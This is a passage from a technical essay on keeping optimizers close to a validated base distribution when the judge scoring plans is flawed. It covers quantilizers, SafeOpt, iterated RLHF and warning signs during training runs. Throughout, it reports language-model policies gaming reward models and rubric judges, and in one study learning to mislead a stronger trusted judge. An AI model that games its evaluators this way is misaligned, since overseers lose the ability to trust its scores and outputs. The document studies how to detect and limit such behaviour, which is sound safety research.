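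Suppose the builders find a type C plan and the corrected judge scores the whole type at −10. The top 1% of the base distribution now consists entirely of type B plans, and the quantilizer's true value rises from 0.69 to 0.8. Even an unlimited search would pick type B. This assumes that correcting the judge on one type C plan also corrects it on all the others, which is easy in this example because they are identical.

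Replacing the base distribution too soon is risky. If type C plans make up 1% of the quantilizer's output, there is a 37% chance that 100 verdicts will include none of them. If the builders then make that output the new base distribution, another draw from the top 1% would select only type C plans. A draw from the top 10% would raise their share only to 10%, and 30 verdicts would then have about a 96% chance of including at least one.

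An unlimited search would reveal type C even faster, since the first plan it returned would be of that type. But short steps are better when a plan must be carried out to get a verdict, because the quantilizer's test plans are worth 0.69 on average, more than ordinary plans, while every plan from the unlimited search is worth −10. An unlimited search also keeps returning the same kind of plan, so it reveals one error and gives no information about type B. Extreme plans are also probably the most likely to mislead the people giving the verdicts.

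### SafeOpt, a loop with a proof

There is a proof for this loop in a simpler case, where a plan is a choice of a few numbers and each trial measures the plan's true value directly, with some noise. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) wanted to choose electrical stimulation for patients with spinal injuries without ever trying a setting that caused pain. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, looks for the best setting while keeping the value of every trial above a safety threshold, h.

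SafeOpt needs at least one setting that is known to be safe. It also needs a smoothness limit, L, which is the most that true value can change per unit of distance between settings. After each trial, it fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process, which gives every setting an estimated value and a margin of error. It treats a new setting x′ as safe if some setting x already in the safe set satisfies

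lower bound for x − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h

For example, a city might charge a $5 toll with a value of 0.6 and require every toll it tries to have a value of at least 0.4. If changing the toll by $1 never changes its value by more than 0.1, every toll from $3 to $7 is safe to try. If the city then tries $7 and measures a value of 0.7, tolls up to $10 are also safe (ignoring noise).

If tolls between $10 and $13 are worth less than 0.4 but an $18 toll is worth 0.8, SafeOpt will never find the $18 toll. Any result that certified a toll beyond the gap would also certify the unsafe tolls inside it. Sui and colleagues point out that no other algorithm with the same starting set, smoothness limit and measurement accuracy could establish that such a setting is safe. They therefore measure success against the best setting that safe steps can reach, which may be much worse than the best one overall.

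SafeOpt comes with a proof that, with high probability, every setting it tries is safe and, after enough trials, it finds one whose value is within a chosen distance ε of the best reachable value. The number of trials the proof requires grows with the size of the reachable region and with 1/ε².

SafeOpt chooses its next trial from settings that might be the best and settings whose results might certify new ones as safe. It tries the one whose result is most uncertain. Builders with several judges might similarly ask for verdicts on plans where the judges disagree. In tests on simulated functions, a simpler method that tried only the most promising safe settings sometimes got stuck, because it never tested mediocre settings at the edge of the safe region. Builders of a value judge may likewise need to ask for verdicts on some plans they don't expect to use.

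Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on recorded film ratings, using the average rating as the threshold, and on muscle responses to spinal stimulation in injured rats. SafeOpt very rarely chose anything below the threshold, while a standard search with no safety rule soon did. For one viewer, the standard search's fourth recommendation was below the threshold.

The smoothness assumption is hard to apply to written plans. Replacing "shame" with "shave" in the scenario from Schröder and colleagues changed people's verdict, but the two versions would be very close under any distance measure based on wording. Builders would need a distance measure based on what plans do, and would need to know how fast true value can change with that distance.

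Another difficulty is that the proof requires very wide margins of error. With its formula and a 5% chance of failure, the margin at the hundredth trial is over 360 standard deviations on each side, even if 100 trials could provide only one nat of information about the function. An engineer who chooses a narrower margin gets faster progress but loses the guarantee. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that algorithms of this type rely on the assumption that a suitable margin is available, and that some popular variants don't use the smoothness limit when they compute the safe set.

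*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to handle several safety requirements at once and uses it to tune robots. It also proves that the safe set must grow within a limited number of trials unless it can't grow any further. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applies this version to the settings of a wireless network.

### Using test data to choose the length of a step

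When a language model writes the plans, builders can measure a step by its density ratio, without needing a distance between plans. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use records from a safe policy to set the largest density ratio an untested policy may have.

Each record contains an action and its loss, such as 1 if the action broke a rule and 0 if it didn't. The builders set the average loss they will tolerate, say 0.05. To estimate the loss under a given cap on the density ratio, the method weights each recorded loss by how much more likely the capped policy makes that action. It starts with strict caps and loosens them only as long as every cap along the way passes. A cap passes if its estimated loss, plus an allowance for losses the records don't show, is within the tolerated average. Choosing the loosest cap with an acceptable estimate would instead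 favor estimates that happen to be too low, which is the optimizer's curse again. Rejection sampling then produces actions from the capped policy.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss stays within the stated tolerance even with a limited number of records, and they extend the proof to repeated rounds. In their tests on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit on risk improved the search because it wasted fewer trials on designs nobody could make.

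The guarantee requires a known maximum loss and an environment that doesn't change between rounds. It also limits only the average loss. If a late bus and a collapsed bridge both count as a loss of 1, a tolerance of 0.05 allows either in one plan out of twenty.

### Fresh labels in each round

Chatbot developers have used a looser version of the loop for years. Ackermann and colleagues cite Christiano and colleagues (2017) for the practice of updating a reward model during training with data from the current policy. Bai and colleagues ran repeated rounds of updates on a chatbot in 2022. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) write in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that Bai's team did so because its reward models were unreliable among high-scoring answers, which were scarce in the training data.

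Wolf and colleagues studied four such rounds using a 410-million-parameter chatbot and 70-million-parameter reward models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human annotators and compared answers to 1,000 prompts in each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large divergences, as long as the policy restarted from the original chatbot each time. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

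Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. But reward models trained only on the latest labels, with no more data than in the first round, also did much better than the first-round model. So fresh labels helped both by covering the policy's current answers and by adding more data.

Restarting from the original chatbot keeps the anchor fixed while validation extends further. Policies that instead continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth, so a better judge didn't repair the damage from training against an earlier one.

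The experiment doesn't show how well short steps would work. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so a policy could move hundreds of nats before the next labels arrived. After a move that large, the new labels cover the policy's current outputs but almost none of the region it crossed to get there.

The loop can also correct a score written by hand. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) did this in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments where Laidlaw and colleagues tested occupancy penalties. They trained a policy on the flawed score, collected preferences between its behavior and a reference policy's, and fitted a correction to those preferences. The correction changes the score as little as possible where it already ranks the two behaviors correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the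 correction favors lowering the worse behavior's score over raising the better one's.

After two corrections, this method did much better than every alternative in three environments and matched the best alternative in the traffic environment. The alternatives included optimizing the original score under the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties. The method worked even with a randomly initialized reference policy, because the reference policy only has to provide a useful comparison. The results are averages of three runs. The true reward function generated the preferences, so no person had to assess a strange policy.

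When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues optimized the repaired scores for longer than they had during the repairs, results held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulators but eventually got worse in the glucose simulator. The repairs had addressed only the errors that the shorter search found.

Baldo and colleagues tried to correct their reward model for clinical counseling with fewer resources. They listed 20 habits that the model seemed to encourage, such as asking several questions at once. They then built about 15,000 new training pairs and added them to the original 30,000 examples. Each new pair had one high-scoring reply with none of these habits and one reply with at least one of them. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as before on test data (78.6%, up from 78.5%). A new policy still exploited it, mostly in new ways.

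The added pairs contained no new human verdicts, and the better replies were chosen partly by using the old reward model. The result shows that removing a list of known errors may not be enough, but it doesn't show that new human verdicts would fail.

Dynalize is a method that corrects the reward during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and may add a description of one new bad habit to a list. A smaller model then checks every answer for the listed habits and subtracts 0.5 from the answer's reward for each one it finds. With the reward model alone, the counseling benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 near the end of training. With Dynalize, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. In creative writing, a policy trained on the reward model alone came to use the word "galactic" in almost every story. Dynalize can find a habit only after it appears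 in several answers, so it suits errors that do little harm the first few times.

### Moving the anchor without new verdicts

A reference reset makes the current policy the new anchor after a fixed number of training steps. The KL penalty then measures distance from that policy, but nobody checks any of its outputs. If training fully converges before each reset, the policy after k rounds is

p(x) ∝ b(x) · exp( k · s(x) / β )

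Each round multiplies the odds by the same exponential factor, so k rounds give exactly the same result as a single round with the weaker penalty β/k.

In the three-plan example, one round with a β of 0.5 leaves the true value at 0.503. Five rounds with resets lower it to 0.42, and ten lower it to −2.53, the same results as single rounds with a β of 0.1 and 0.05. In theory, then, resets without new verdicts only loosen the limit.

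In practice, Ackermann and colleagues found that they can do much better than a fixed penalty. They trained models to summarize forum posts. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied both the training preferences and the final evaluations. The table shows how often it scored a model's summary above a reference summary.

| Model | Before training | Fixed KL penalty | With reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
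| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, no fixed penalty weight matched the resets. The researchers also tried keeping the original anchor and using a penalty weight of β/i in round i, which has the same theoretical target as the resets. This beat a fixed penalty but not the resets. In another comparison, runs with resets and with a suitably weaker fixed penalty reached similar judge scores after 1,200 steps, but the run with resets had a much higher gold score.

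Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the route training takes, which the formula leaves out because it describes only where training would end up. After each reset, the judge score rose quickly and then leveled off. If training continued past that point, the policy settled into a flatter region, where small changes to its parameters barely changed the score. The reward model was also more accurate on the policy's answers there, so the next round had a better starting point.

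### Favoring flat peaks

Their explanation relies on true value changing gradually. If a judge gives very different scores to two nearly identical answers, and their true values are close, at least one of the scores must be wrong. A policy on a sharp peak in the judge's scores is therefore more likely to be exploiting an error. Gradient regularization steers training away from such peaks by maximizing

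expected judge score − γ · ‖gradient‖²

The gradient measures how steeply the expected score changes as the model's parameters change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To apply the penalty, the researchers compute the gradient, shift the parameters slightly in that direction and compute the gradient again on the same answers. The difference between the two gradients gives the direction in which the slope gets steeper. The penalty raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

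The table compares the methods on the tasks from the earlier discussion of KL penalties. The first three rows show how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, and the others show the share of math problems solved.

| Task | Model size | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 0.5 billion | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
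| General instructions | 1.5 billion | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| General instructions | 3 billion | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Math, language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 24.2% | – | 41.0% |
| Math, language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |
| Math, rule | 0.5 billion | 44.2% | – | 56.2% |
| Math, rule | 1.5 billion | 72.4% | – | 75.7% |

Resets no longer clearly outperformed the KL penalty on general instructions. Gradient regularization did best in every row, though the ranking varied when the researchers repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the most accurate of three reward models, resets reached 42.4% and gradient regularization 40.2%.

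Neither method gives the judge new information, so both depend on its errors forming sharp peaks. The errors a small judge makes on confusing strings of brackets may well have this shape. But a judge that overrates every plan written in a confident tone makes a broad, flat error. Ackermann and colleagues warn that regularization could even encourage hacking in such a case, although they didn't observe this. Their proof also assumes that actions vary continuously, which text does not. True value may not be smooth either, even in math, where changing one digit makes a correct answer wrong.

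### How the steps multiply

If the anchor moves after every round, the density ratios multiply. Five rounds with a q of 0.1 can make a plan 100,000 times as likely as it was under the original base distribution. The bound on expected harm loosens by the same factor, so it soon offers little protection.

The best reply is that a dangerous type of plan can usually be detected before it becomes common. Suppose one in a million plans from the original distribution is of a type that always fools the judge, and the builders collect 300 trusted verdicts per round.

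| Round | Share of the misleading type | Chance that 300 verdicts include one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 4 | 1% | 95% |
| 5 | 10% | nearly 100% |

After four rounds and 1,200 verdicts, the chance of having missed the type every time is under 4%. Finding it that reliably in the original distribution would take over 3 million verdicts. With reference resets alone, the type's share would grow in the same way, but nobody would be checking for it.

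This protection works only if the verdict process recognizes the bad plan, the harm is small enough to survive a few times, and each step is short. If a type of plan went from one in a million to one in ten in a single step, that would skip the rounds in which it is common enough to find but still rare enough to do little damage.

### When the verdicts themselves become unreliable

People's standards may shift with the plans they see. After a month of judging ambitious plans, a panel may start to see a reckless one as moderate, and the corrected judge would then learn the new standard. The experiments by Wolf and colleagues and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues can't measure this, because their labels came from a fixed model or reward function. To detect such a shift, builders could mix unmarked plans from earlier rounds into each new batch. If the panel's verdicts on the old plans have changed,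 its verdicts on the new ones need to be adjusted or checked by a fresh panel. A changed verdict could also mean that the panel has learned something, so the builders would have to ask why it changed.

Evaluators may be unable to assess the new plans at all, which is a harder problem. Experts can struggle even with short answers. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists who shared a calibrated scoring guide still agreed poorly when they rated language models' responses. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, policies learned to mislead the stronger model that served as the trusted judge, so collecting more of its judgments would have reinforced the error.

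A SafeOpt-style rule works well when evaluators are merely unsure. Their noisy verdicts give wide margins of error, so the lower bound fails to clear the threshold and the region stops growing. Confident mistakes, however, would let the region grow toward flawed plans. Builders can reduce that risk by having a separate group look for flaws in plans the panel has approved, and by planting plans with known hidden flaws to measure how many the panel catches. If the panel catches fewer in each round, its verdicts can't support extending the search further.

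Some effects appear long after the verdict. A housing plan may look excellent for two years and cause a shortage in the tenth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could compare complete courses of insulin treatment, lasting up to 5,760 steps, because they used a simulator, but no one can run a real city ten years forward to compare housing plans. Builders can instead test early verdicts against the recorded later results of old plans. If two-year verdicts predicted ten-year results well for past housing plans, that supports using them for similar new plans, but gives less support for using them on a plan that works in a new way. When early verdicts can't predict some effects, the builders have to wait for those effects to appear before moving the anchor again, so the slowest important one limits how often they can move it.

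### Plans that nobody can try first

The loop works poorly for plans that can't be undone. SafeOpt assumes that every trial starts from the same state, whatever happened in the trial before. Sui and colleagues describe earlier work by Moldovan and Abbeel that drops this assumption and restricts exploration to policies that can, with high probability, recover from every state they visit. A policy that meets this condition doesn't always exist, and the algorithms are far more complex and have no proof of convergence.

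Builders can often test part of an irreversible plan. Before a city demolishes a highway, it can close the road for three months and measure the traffic. The closure is reversible, and it tests the prediction most likely to be wrong. It doesn't test how the neighborhood will change over twenty years, or whether the city could afford to rebuild the road. For those questions, the builders still have only the evidence they had before the trial, which is simulations, comparable cases and a panel's opinion.

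Some irreversible plans have no informative reversible part. Verdicts on other plans can improve the judge, but they don't bring these plans inside the validated region. Builders could let the loop expand freely among reversible plans and keep a separate, much tighter limit on irreversible ones, with the anchor fixed at plans people have already carried out. That would require a reliable way to tell the two kinds apart, and an optimizer would gain from any irreversible plan misclassified as reversible.

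## Setting the limit and counting what it gives up

For every limit described so far, including the tighter one for irreversible plans, builders have to choose a value for β, q or a margin of error. Their test results determine how far from the base distribution they can justify going.

### From clean tests to a limit

Suppose a panel examines n independent plans from the base distribution and finds no serious failures, meaning plans that would do serious harm. If the true failure rate were f, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − f)^n. This falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so the builders can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. A quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely, which gives

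failure rate under the quantilizer ≤ 3 / (n · q)

Keeping failures under 1% with a q of 0.01 therefore takes about 30,000 clean tests. If the panel finds one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the builders need about 47,000 tests.

The same 30,000 clean tests justify far less movement when the limit applies to an average. A policy's divergence from the base distribution can't be smaller than the divergence between their failure rates. The table shows the loosest setting that, by this bound, guarantees a failure rate of at most 1%.

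| Type of limit | Loosest setting |
|---|---|
| Cap on the density ratio | 100 (a q of 0.01) |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.98 |
| KL divergence | 0.036 nats |

A KL budget of 4.6 nats, the most a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 can use, would guarantee only that failures stay below about 57%. The budget doesn't control which plans become more common, so a policy could use all of it on failures.

The judge can score all 30,000 plans with little compute, so the panel may need to examine only the top 300, which represent what the quantilizer would draw. If all 300 are clean, the failure rate is again below about 1%. Retraining the judge changes which plans reach the top, so this result holds only for the judge that did the scoring, whereas a clean result on all 30,000 holds for any judge.

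With the method of Prinster and colleagues, about 9,900 clean records would be enough for a cap of 100 and a tolerance of 1%. It controls the failure rate averaged over all the test samples the builders might have drawn, while the 3/n rule holds for 95% of those samples. The method's guarantee also includes an allowance that is larger when replacing one record would change the chosen cap a lot.

A failure rate of 1% is far too high for catastrophes. Keeping those below one in a million with the same q would take 300 million clean tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures from smaller samples. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that a model gives a dangerous answer, such as instructions for making chlorine gas, even if it never gives one in testing. The highest of these probabilities rise in a regular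 way as the number of prompts grows, so the researchers fit a line to the top ten and extend it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

That method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. It also requires that failures be recognizable. Builders can name a dangerous recipe in advance, but they may not know what a disastrous housing plan looks like.

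Another option is to search for failures deliberately. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) train a second model to find outputs that score badly, then train the main model to avoid them. In a small test with two-token outputs, ordinary training soon stopped reducing the probability of offensive words because the model rarely produced any. The new method kept reducing it, with almost no change in average reward. But the method searches for low-scoring outputs, and type C plans score high, so builders would need a different judge to guide the search.

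### When clean tests mislead

The 3/n rule applies only to the distribution that produced the test plans. If the builders test 30,000 plans from a city's archive and then quantilize a language model, they have measured the wrong failure rate. A failure that is 20 times as common in the model's plans as in the archive could occur 20% of the time instead of 1%. If the failure never occurs in the archive, the tests put no limit on its rate. The same problem arises when someone removes absurd-looking plans before the panel meets but leaves them in the base distribution.

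Tests must also be independent. Builders might collect 30,000 plans, 100 for each of 300 requests. If failures depend mainly on the request, the plans are closer to 300 independent tests than to 30,000. The bound on the base failure rate is then 1%, and with a q of 0.01 the bound on the quantilizer's failure rate is 100%.

A panel can also miss failures. If it recognizes only one serious failure in ten, the builders need 300,000 clean tests instead of 30,000. If it never recognizes a certain type of failure, no number of tests is enough. The builders can plant flaws to measure how often the panel misses them, but only for the kinds of flaw they already know about.

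The most harmful misses are on plans the judge also overrates, because an optimizer selects those. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two evaluators accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims each one accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

both accept = p₁ · p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

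If a judge and an evaluator each accept 10% of bad plans, both accept the same bad plan 1% of the time when their errors are independent and 6% of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.56.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured that correlation in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two earlier papers, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that errors become more alike as models improve.

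Using a model from another developer may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that models from the same developer make more similar errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost the same error correlation within one provider's frontier models as between providers. Gorbett and colleagues compared classifiers that read true-or-false verdicts from the internal activity of 15 models. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

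Six frontier judges carried as much information as 1.9 independent ones, and adding five much weaker open-weight judges raised this to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different developers.

Builders can find some shared errors without trusted verdicts. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which was true. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. Builders could ask judges whether plan X is better than plan Y, and then whether Y is better than X. But this check can't detect judges that prefer the worse plan in answer to both questions.

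Human review isn't a complete remedy either, because a judge that learns to predict people's verdicts will also learn many of their mistakes. A human panel may therefore approve the same bad plans the judge does.

### Warning signs during a run

Tests before a run can't show everything an optimizer will find, so builders also need to watch the run. They can track whether fresh verdicts improve along with the judge score, how fast density ratios grow, and how much several judges disagree.

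The most direct sign of trouble is a judge score that rises while fresh verdicts stay flat or get worse. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to grade each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Claude's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising to 72%.

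The direction in which the two scores move matters more than the gap between them. A judge that is always 20 points too generous produces a constant gap, but it can't make one score fall while the other rises. The second judge cost 20 times as much per token, so the researchers could afford it only for occasional checks.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) use a more specific measure. At each check, they take the criteria that the training judge has newly marked as satisfied and calculate what share a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejects. With a weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In every run, the training judge's score was highest at or near the end, so watching it would not have shown when to stop.

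They also tested a signal that doesn't require a second judge. It compares the probability the model assigns to a set of answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. The difference shrinks as the model learns to satisfy the rubric unprompted. It was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the stronger panel's score peaked. Builders who use any such signal to choose a stopping point should test the chosen version of the model on new plans, because the version that looked best probably benefited from some luck.

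Growing density ratios are a second warning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, advises engineers to watch for sudden rises in KL divergence, less varied output and a shrinking spread of rewards. According to the guide, most failed runs show such signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks down. When a policy is exploiting a judge, however, the reward may never break down. The guide recommends setting thresholds before the run starts, which also makes it harder to explain away a bad reading.

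A run can be unsafe even when its KL divergence is small. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the judge score of a model trained on legal questions rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007. If this figure is an average per token, a 300-token answer would have a total divergence of about 2 nats. Builders should track the total for a whole plan and also the largest density ratios, which an average can hide.

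Growing disagreement among judges suggests that the search has reached plans where their training no longer determines the score. Continued agreement is weaker evidence of safety, because the judges may share an error. Gorbett and colleagues tried to detect shared errors using the confidence of the less confident of two models. On familiar material, this ranked a shared error as more suspicious than a correct agreement 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their detectors scored only 64% to 66% on new datasets.

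Disagreement among judges may also be a poor guide to which plans need verdicts. Afrin and Shihab found no advantage in choosing examples by disagreement, and they cite a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which this method did no better than random selection. Builders should get at least some of their verdicts on randomly chosen plans from the current policy, since these can also reveal errors the judges agree on.

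### A very good plan with no precedent

So far, the three-plan example has included only one kind of good plan worth looking for, and it is fairly common. We now add type D, an unprecedented plan with a base probability of one in a million. Its true value is 3, almost four times that of type B, and the judge scores it correctly.

A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 picks type D with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. Since type D is worth 2.2 more than type B, picking it this rarely adds only about 0.0002 to the expected true value. A policy that always picks type D has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats and a chi-squared divergence of nearly a million.

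Other limits can be much more permissive. A policy with a KL budget of 4.6 nats could choose type D about 38% of the time. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy would choose it almost every time, because type D's score of 3 easily outweighs its rarity.

But suppose a type E is as rare as type D and also scores 3, but has a true value of −10. Every limit based only on scores and base probabilities treats the two types identically. The KL penalty would pick each about half the time, for an average true value of −3.5. Any cap loose enough to let a policy always choose type D would also let it always choose type E.

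Choosing among the plans that score 3 is better than choosing type B only if fewer than about 17% of them are type E. To be 95% confident of this, the builders need 17 clean verdicts on randomly chosen plans with that score. If type E were worth −1,000, the share would have to be below 0.22%, and confirming that with the same confidence would take about 1,400 clean verdicts.

These numbers are much smaller than 30,000 because the tests concentrate on the plans in question. The difficulty is getting the verdicts. If a panel can recognize type E on paper, 17 verdicts take little effort. If someone has to carry out a plan to learn its value, even one type E plan may do too much damage. Testing in steps can help when less extreme versions of the plan exist, but an unprecedented plan may not have any.

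### What limits have cost in experiments

Researchers have measured some of these losses, mostly on tasks with known answers. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) used a tiny language model that multiplies single digits. For each of 64 problems, the automatic checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In the setting where the accepted wrong answer differed from problem to problem, the model reached an accuracy of 0.978 when trained without a KL penalty and 0.821 when trained with a penalty with a β of 0.3.

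The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains the loss. Under that policy, two answers with the same score keep their relative odds from the base model, so the penalty preserves the base model's mixture of right answers and wrong answers that the judge accepts. Training without the penalty improved the mixture. Each wrong answer earned reward on one problem but lost reward on the other 63, and because the problems shared parameters, the model learned to avoid that answer everywhere.

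This benefit disappeared when the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems. At a higher learning rate, training without a penalty then made that wrong answer much more common. How much a limit gives up therefore depends on which mistakes the checker makes, which builders seldom know in advance. The model had only about 100,000 parameters and the researchers planted the errors, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about large models.

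A limit can also save effort, as it did in molecule-design tests by Prinster and colleagues, where more than 80% of the designs from an unrestricted policy were soon unusable. However, the limits that helped still allowed failure rates above 60%. Such rates may be acceptable when a failure wastes one trial, but not when it harms people.

A separate question is whether reinforcement learning would find type D plans even without a limit. Researchers study this by giving a model many attempts at each problem before and after training. If training only makes the model more reliable, the original model should solve as many problems as the trained one, given enough attempts.

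For mathematics, ordinary reinforcement learning mostly seems to improve reliability. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave five models 256 attempts at each problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved at least once by an average of 0.5 percentage points. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes cases where training raises success on the first attempt, but the trained model no longer finds solutions that the original model could reach in many attempts.

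This is partly because a model in training learns from the answers it samples. If all the answers to a problem fail, they receive the same reward, and the model has nothing to learn from comparing them. With 16 samples per request, a one-in-a-million plan would appear for only one request in 62,500. Training might still reach such a plan gradually, by rewarding plans that resemble it.

Tool use may offer more room for discovery. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions that required two searches, where the second depended on the result of the first. Of 100 questions, the trained model solved five that the original had missed in 64 attempts, and missed one that the original had solved. That difference could be due to chance. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the number of newly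 solved problems equaled the number lost, at three each.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) attributes many of the apparent conflicts in this field to how well the original model suits the task. It also cites longer training runs that kept finding new solutions on some difficult coding tasks. Failing 256 times doesn't prove a solution was out of reach, because type D plans would almost never appear in so few attempts.

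The largest gain in these experiments came when Cai, Fang and colleagues added new information, about 20 worked solutions from a teacher model in each of three rounds. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose to 9.8 percentage points above the original model's. Loosening a limit might not have achieved this, because the model had no successful attempts to learn from. For an unprecedented plan, though, there may be no teacher who knows the answer.

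These results suggest that setting a limit often gives up less than the full value of type D, since an ordinary search may not find such plans anyway. The loss will grow as search improves. The models in the experiments by Cai, Fang and colleagues and by Zhai and colleagues had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about what much stronger models can discover.

### Whether to accept the loss

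One view is that builders should accept the loss because some disasters are permanent. A good plan they reject this year will often still be available next year, when they have more evidence. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that staying near a familiar policy gives up the best policies, but call it a reasonable way to try to avoid catastrophic ones.

Even a small chance of failure matters a lot when the loss is permanent. Suppose a city carries out one type B plan a year, for a total value of 80 over a century. A plan that scores 3 offers 2.2 more than a type B plan. If a bad outcome would end all later plans, the city should refuse the plan whenever the chance of that is above about 2.7%, even though the extra benefit is nearly three times what the city would otherwise gain that year.

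But waiting can also cause permanent losses. People who die before builders approve a treatment don't benefit from it. This is the best argument for a second view, that builders should improve the judge instead of tightening the limit. A limit gives up value every time someone uses it. If the judge scored all five types of plan correctly, an unlimited search would find type D and gain 3, while the best quantilizer in the original example gets about 0.69.

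There is good evidence that better judges help. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak judge, performance on an independent medical test peaked at step 200 and later lost a quarter of its gain. With a stronger judge, performance kept improving until the end of training. Li and colleagues found that it also matters which errors builders fix. Removing the one wrong answer that every problem accepted left the model's accuracy at 0.987, compared with 0.909 after removing the same number of scattered errors. At a higher learning rate, the difference was 38 percentage points.

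Some changes to training help even when the judge stays the same. Yang and colleagues randomly ignored 30% to 50% of the rubric at each training step, so the model couldn't rely on satisfying any one criterion. On science questions, the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak when they ignored half the rubric, compared with 21.5 points when they used all of it.

None of these improvements removed the problem. Even with the stronger judge, the panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment unanimously rejected at least 15% of the newly credited criteria. A more accurate judge can justify a looser limit, but someone has to measure its accuracy on the plans the looser limit would allow.

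A third view is that the limit should depend on the stakes, whether people can undo the plan, and whether an independent check is available. With 30,000 clean tests, the 3/n rule gives a different q for each failure rate the builders will accept.

| Acceptable failure rate | Smallest q | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001 | A bus timetable that the city can change next week |
| 1% | 0.01 | A road closure lasting a year |
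| 0.1% | 0.1 | Demolition of a highway |
| 0.01% | 1 | A change to the treatment of drinking water |

In the last row, the tests don't justify any selection by score, so the builders would have to use the base distribution unchanged or find other evidence. Prinster and colleagues' method makes this kind of variation practical because it can apply different risk tolerances to the same trained policy without retraining.

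This view seems best supported, because experiments have found both large benefits and large harms from the same kind of limit. In math experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, for example, the KL penalty hurt a small model when a rule checked the answers but helped a larger one when a language model judged them. One setting for every task would have been wrong in at least one of these cases. The approach depends on the builders classifying plans correctly, and they should do this before the search begins so that the optimizer can't influence the classification. When they can't tell whether a plan is reversible, the argument for accepting the loss applies.

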